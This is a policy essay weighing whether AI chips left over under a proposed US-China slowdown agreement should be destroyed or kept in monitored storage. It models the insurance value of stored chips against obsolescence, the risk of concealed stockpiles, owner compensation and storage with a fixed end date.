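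Scher and colleagues describe this as a compromise between safety and what governments might accept. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world instead decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them. They chose the milder plan so that people could keep using existing AI models, and they rely on inspections and enforcement to stop any country that breaks the agreement.

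Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, whatever their share of the world's computing power. They therefore reject an argument similar to the one from obsolescence, that old chips may not need to be tracked down because new ones will soon make up most of the total. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that AI will not always take enormous amounts of computing power to build. If that is right, a chip could become more dangerous as it ages, even as its price falls.

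Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a simpler deal in which the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reaches some level of capability. He argues that inspectors can easily confirm that a chip is in pieces, but would find it much harder to confirm that a working chip isn't helping to advance AI. He treats this as a fallback because he thinks a well-run comprehensive deal would be better, since it would let both countries keep using their chips for safety research and ordinary business. Daniel Kokotajlo has made a related proposal called "Cull the GPUs".

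Krueger (2026), in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, proposes getting rid of both the chips and the factories that make them. He wants to avoid a choice between letting dangerous AI spread and having governments watch everything people do with computers. He thinks the plan becomes less effective the longer governments wait, since there will be more advanced chips to find and more places able to make them. The obsolescence argument, by contrast, implies that old chips get easier to give up over time.

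*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, uses chips very differently. In it, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries keep advancing slowly. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and put all of them in data centers that both sides can audit.

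Plan A would then build many more chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the scenario's writers, argues that chips are easier to guard than algorithms, which can leak. Extra computing power would also let developers choose safer but less efficient methods. However, a large stock of chips, which the essay calls "dry tinder", would make a renewed race much faster if the deal broke down.

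Plan A puts the new American data centers in Mongolia and the new Chinese ones in Canada. Neither country could defend its site against the rival next door, but it could destroy the chips before the rival captured them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* mentions another method, kill switches controlled by the rival. After the destruction, both countries would fall back on "cold storage" stashes of chips, whose sizes they would have agreed on in advance. They would have less computing power in total, but the balance between them would be roughly the same as before the deal.

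These stashes are the closest thing in any of the proposals to a warhead reserve. Obsolescence would matter less once both sides had destroyed their new data centers, which is the only time the stashes matter. A chip stored for ten years would be far behind the ones in those data centers, but after their destruction it might be among the best that either side had left, at least until factories made more.

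Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove to other countries what a chip had been doing, or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Chips made earlier would lack this processor, so Aarne and Petrie would count them using manufacturers' records, register them, inspect some at random, and recall a portion for retrofitting. They would register even fairly weak chips, because a registry costs little and the chips might turn out to be more dangerous than expected. They propose destruction, at a trusted facility, for devices that have failed.

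Aarne and Petrie come closest to arguing from obsolescence when they discuss better algorithms. These let a small cluster do more, but they usually help large clusters too, so whoever has the most chips should stay ahead and be able to defend against everyone else. Governing the most advanced systems would then probably be enough. On this view, an old chip matters less each year, which is a reason to leave it alone rather than destroy it.

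### What a stored chip is worth as insurance

A reserve pays off only if the agreement collapses, and what it is worth then depends on how long it has been in storage. Suppose that in each year the agreement is still in force, it has a probability p of collapsing before the year ends. The reserve loses a fraction d of its remaining worth each year. The chance that the collapse comes in year t is:

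p × (1 − p)<sup>t−1</sup>

The factor (1 − p)<sup>t−1</sup> is the chance that the agreement survives all the earlier years. By the end of year t, the reserve has (1 − d)<sup>t</sup> of its starting worth. Multiplying these together and adding up every possible year gives the expected value of the hedge, H, as a share of what the reserve was worth when it went into storage:

H = p(1 − d) / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)]

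With a 5 percent yearly chance of collapse and chips that lose 28 percent of their value a year, the first year contributes 0.05 × 0.72, or 0.036. Each later year contributes 0.684 (0.95 × 0.72) times as much as the year before. The total is 0.036 / (1 − 0.684), or about 0.11. On these assumptions, a government that destroys its chips on the first day gives up insurance worth about 11 percent of the chips' starting value.

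The formula doesn't discount the future any further, so a benefit in year 20 counts as much as the same benefit in year 1. A government that cared less about distant years would value a slowly aging reserve less, but it would hardly change its valuation of a reserve that provides nearly all its benefit in the first few years.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, this is 1 − 0.5<sup>1/10</sup>, or 6.7 percent a year. The table shows the value of the hedge at both rates.

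| Yearly loss of worth | 5% yearly chance of collapse | 6.7% yearly chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 28% (the 2024 estimate for chip prices) | 11% | 15% |
| 5% (a slow decline, similar to tritium's) | 49% | 56% |
| 1% (chips that fail but don't become obsolete) | 83% | 87% |

For 100,000 H100s bought at $31,000 each, the first column comes to about $350 million, $1.5 billion and $2.6 billion. The speed of obsolescence therefore makes a large difference to what the owner gives up, and this part of the argument for destruction is sound. But even $350 million is a noticeable sum, and the 28 percent is a rate for prices, while a government that wanted the chips to train a model during a crisis might value them much more highly than the market did. Under a production freeze, the bottom row is the most realistic.

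Storage costs must be subtracted from these figures. With a 5 percent yearly chance of collapse, the agreement lasts 20 years on average, so the expected total cost is 20 times the yearly cost. No public estimate of the yearly cost seems to exist. A rough guess for 100,000 chips is $10 million a year, or $100 per chip, made up of 50 guards and inspectors at $150,000 each and $2.5 million for a dry, secure building. The expected total would then be $2,000 per chip. The hedge is worth about $3,500 per chip at the 28 percent rate, so storage would still be worth paying for, but only narrowly.

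But the owner doesn't have to pay for storage indefinitely. The expected benefit each year is 5 percent of the chip's remaining value. At the 28 percent rate, this benefit falls below $100 in the ninth year, and a sensible owner would then get rid of the chip. Stopping after eight years raises the net value of the hedge from about $1,500 to about $2,700 per chip. If the chips lost only 1 percent of their value a year, the hedge would be worth more than $25,000 per chip and the cost of storage would hardly matter.

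### Why would a rival want them destroyed?

Rapid obsolescence reduces what each side loses by destroying its own stored chips, but it may reduce what each side gains from the destruction of the other's chips by just as much. If the chips will soon be worth very little, the other side has little to fear from them and should be willing to leave them alone. A negotiator who urges a rival to give up its chips because they are nearly worthless will likely be asked why they need to be destroyed.

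The owner of a chip reserve and its rival may judge the chips by different measures. A government that wants to keep up in a race cares how its chips compare with everyone else's. Someone who fears that any country might build uncontrollable AI cares what the chips can do in absolute terms, and that can grow while they sit in storage because training methods improve. If chip production continues, the reserve can become less useful in a race each year and more dangerous to the world. The owner would then lose little by destroying it, and everyone else would still benefit.

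This reply works only for governments that are mainly worried about AI itself. A government mainly worried about its rival would compare chips the same way the owner does, and would not feel threatened by an outdated reserve. The reply also works only if the agreement controls newer chips. Destroying 100,000 old chips won't make the world much safer if a country has millions of newer ones in unmonitored use.

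A more practical reason for a rival to prefer destruction is that it ends the need for inspections. Inspectors have to monitor stored chips for as long as the chips exist. Aarne and Petrie want chips fitted with their guarantee processors to log when they are on and off, and they want owners to explain any period when a chip was off, because somebody could use that time to tamper with the hardware. A chip in a warehouse might be off for years, so inspectors would have to depend on seals, cameras and visits instead. Both sides benefit from avoiding this work, even if the chips are nearly useless.

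### The first few years

The calculation above assumes that the agreement is equally likely to collapse in every year. It may be more likely to collapse in its first years, when neither side knows whether the inspections work and each may suspect that the other signed to gain time. The chips are also worth the most in those years.

Suppose the yearly chance of collapse is 15 percent for the first three years and 2 percent after that. The chance of a collapse within ten years is then 47 percent, close to the estimate for Plan A. But at the 28 percent annual rate of loss, the hedge is worth 23 percent of the chips' starting value, compared with 15 percent when a similar risk is spread evenly. A reserve that lasts only three or four years could therefore cover most of the period when its owner is likely to need it.

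The same distrust makes each side more eager to see the other's chips destroyed, so it doesn't rule out a deal and mainly affects how the two sides would carry one out. Each could destroy a tenth of its surplus every month with the other's inspectors present, so that neither was ever more than one monthly batch ahead. Scher and colleagues propose phasing in their whole agreement, with transparency and confidence-building coming before any of the burdensome restrictions.

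Gradual destruction doesn't help if one side has hidden some of its chips, and deeper cuts require much more accurate counts. Suppose each side has 100,000 chips and promises to destroy 90 percent of them, but one conceals 5,000 and destroys 90 percent of the remaining 95,000. It ends up with 14,500, which is 45 percent more than the 10,000 it should have. If both had promised to destroy only half, the cheating side would have just 5 percent more than it should.

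Greenblatt expects each country's intelligence agencies to be able to count the other's chips to within about 5 percent. That seems optimistic, at least for China's chips. Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production from SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg differed by about 50 percent. Governments might do better, particularly if both sides opened their records during negotiations.

An undercount does less harm when surplus chips are stored rather than destroyed. In the example, an honest country that had stored its 90,000 surplus chips could turn them back on after discovering the cheating, which would leave the two sides about equal. A country that had destroyed them would have 10,000 chips against the cheater's 14,500, and it would have to buy or make more. This is a strong reason to keep the chips a little longer in the early years, when nobody trusts the counts.

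### Waiting for the chips to expire

If chips become worthless with age, the parties could avoid arguing about destruction by locking the chips up and waiting. The owner would keep them as insurance while they were still useful, and after six or seven years nobody would care much what happened to them.

Stored chips might not lose value fast enough to make destroying them easier to accept, however. H100 rental prices rose for most of 2026, so even without an agreement, old chips don't get cheaper every year. Under a production freeze, the stored chips would still be among the best in existence. Other policies could have a similar but milder effect. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor to the project proposed a variant of Plan A that would heavily restrict the supply of chips instead of expanding it. He thought this could delay superintelligence by 15 to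 30 years in many scenarios. It would also make stored chips lose value more slowly.

Waiting also leaves a state free to use the chips during the years when they are most powerful. That suits the owner, but other countries want to prevent it. A reserve without an end date may also be kept indefinitely. Chips that cost $100 a year to store could easily stay in storage, as the W84 warhead did after its missile was eliminated.

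### Chips that age at different speeds

If the United States and China promise to destroy equal numbers of chips, they may give up very different amounts of value. The United States can buy the newest chips and China mostly can't, so an old chip faces less competition in China and should lose its value more slowly there. Suppose American chips lost 28 percent of their value a year and Chinese chips 15 percent. With a 5 percent chance each year that the agreement collapses, a stored American chip would be worth 11 percent of its starting value as a hedge against collapse and a Chinese one 22 percent, so China would give up twice as much per chip destroyed. American buyers could also replace their chips sooner if the agreement collapsed.

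The 15 percent figure is invented, but the direction seems right. If so, an American official who says chips go out of date anyway is describing the American situation, and a Chinese official could reasonably answer that the argument doesn't apply to China.

The two sides could try to correct for this by destroying unequal numbers of chips, which in the example means almost two American chips for each Chinese one. They would then have to agree on how fast each side's chips are aging, which depends on smuggling, Chinese factories' progress and future export controls. Each government would have an incentive to exaggerate how long its own chips will last. Destroying the same fraction of each side's total computing power, as in Greenblatt's proposal, is much simpler to negotiate and keeps the ratio between them the same on the day of destruction, but one side could still recover faster than the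 other.

Countries can also differ in how much they depend on AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, raises the possibility that China would deliberately set off the mutual destruction of chips because its economy relied on them less than the American economy did. The same difference would affect a deal to destroy chips at the outset. A country that uses AI throughout its economy would give up more than one that doesn't, even if both destroyed the same number of identical chips.

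### Useful work and compensation

An intact warhead has no civilian use, although the highly enriched uranium from a dismantled one can be diluted to make power-station fuel. An old chip can still do civilian work, and an H100 could run a chatbot, search for new drugs or forecast the weather. At March 2026 rents, an H100 earned about $17,000 a year after running costs, almost five times the $3,500 that storing it as a hedge would be worth at the 28 percent rate. Where lawful work is available, the main cost of destroying a chip is therefore the loss of that work, which the argument about a short-lived reserve leaves out.

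The argument that chips with lawful work aren't surplus, and that a ban on large training runs would also push rents down, is fair for chips that nobody wants. It is weaker for chips that are idle only because inspectors can't check them, since inspection methods may improve. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that engineers could retrofit existing chips with secure monitoring in one to two years if governments were already tracking them. It cites a longer estimate of about four years for producing new chips that can be monitored securely. A government that destroyed its unverifiable chips in the first month might lose chips that could all have returned to useful work by the third year.

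The owners would also want to be paid. Most AI chips belong to companies, and the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Krueger suggests governments buy out the companies involved and pay people who hand in unregistered chips, perhaps well above the normal price.

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI compared AI with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which countries agreed to phase out in 1987. He put the market for those chemicals at around $10 billion and Nvidia's stock at $4 trillion. These figures aren't directly comparable, but he roughly estimated that the AI industry is about one and a half orders of magnitude larger, or around 30 times. That makes a buyout harder, though not impossible.

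Rapid obsolescence makes destroying chips easier to accept because it reduces the value lost. If an H100 loses 28 percent of its value each year, after three years it is worth 37 percent of its original price, or about $11,600. Waiting three years would therefore cut the bill for destroying 100,000 of them from $3.1 billion to $1.2 billion. Destroying the world's entire stock, perhaps 29 million H100-equivalents, would cost about $900 billion at the full H100 price. That estimate is probably too high because newer chips cost less for the same capacity.

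The cost of compensating owners would also depend on the date used to value the chips. A treaty that made most large training runs illegal would lower the value of every chip, so owners would ask for what their chips were worth before the treaty was announced. If they got that price, governments would save nothing by waiting three years to destroy the chips. If governments instead paid what the chips would sell for after three years, the companies would bear the whole loss and would have a good reason to lobby against the agreement.

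### Storage with an end date

One compromise could address several of these problems. The parties could put surplus chips in monitored storage for a fixed number of years and agree at the start to destroy them when that period ends. The owner would have the chips as insurance while trust was lowest, and other countries would know when the reserve would be destroyed.

The table shows how well a five-year term would work, assuming a 5 percent yearly chance of collapse and leaving out storage costs. The last two columns give the hedge value the owner would lose by destroying the chips, as a share of the chips' value when they went into storage.

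| Yearly loss of worth | Share of the hedge's value that falls within five years | Lost by destroying on day one | Lost by destroying after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 85% | 11% | 2% |
| 5% | 40% | 49% | 38% |
| 1% | 26% | 83% | 79% |

At the 28 percent rate, the owner gets 85 percent of the insurance and gives up very little at the end, so it should have little reason to reconsider when the date arrives. A three-year term would still provide 68 percent. Obsolescence is therefore a better argument for destroying chips later than for destroying them now.

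If chips aged slowly, the deadline could be dangerous, because a state whose reserve had kept 95 percent of its value after five years might leave the agreement just before the date to save the reserve. Destroying a fifth of the chips each year would avoid a single deadline. At the 28 percent rate, this schedule would preserve about 63 percent of the hedge's value, which is less than the full five-year term would preserve but more than immediate destruction, which would preserve none.

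The parties could also tie destruction to a measurement instead of a date. For example, they might destroy the stored chips once a new chip on the open market does ten times as much work for the same money. This would probably happen within several years if production continued. Under a freeze it would never happen, so the owners would keep a reserve they could not replace. Countries that wanted the chips gone for good would reasonably object, because a freeze is when a stored reserve gives its owner the biggest advantage over countries without one.

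A state might refuse to destroy its chips when the time came. The record of nuclear arms control is somewhat encouraging, since the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to destroy theirs, and both did. But both sides had decided to give up those missiles. For chips, the parties could make refusal less useful by storing the processors in one country and the servers and network equipment in another, much as the United States keeps inactive warheads without their tritium. A state that broke its promise would then need time to reassemble working clusters, which would give others some warning.

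They could go further and copy Plan A, by storing each side's chips where its rival could reach them or by giving the rival a kill switch. The rival would not have to rely on the owner's promise. But the owner would have a much poorer hedge, because the rival could destroy the chips on the day the agreement collapsed, which is when the owner would want them. According to the critique of Plan A, a government might also use such a switch for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI has no equivalent of the radar that detects incoming nuclear missiles. Few owners would think this worth the trouble for a reserve that will be nearly worthless in five years, and they might prefer to destroy the chips.
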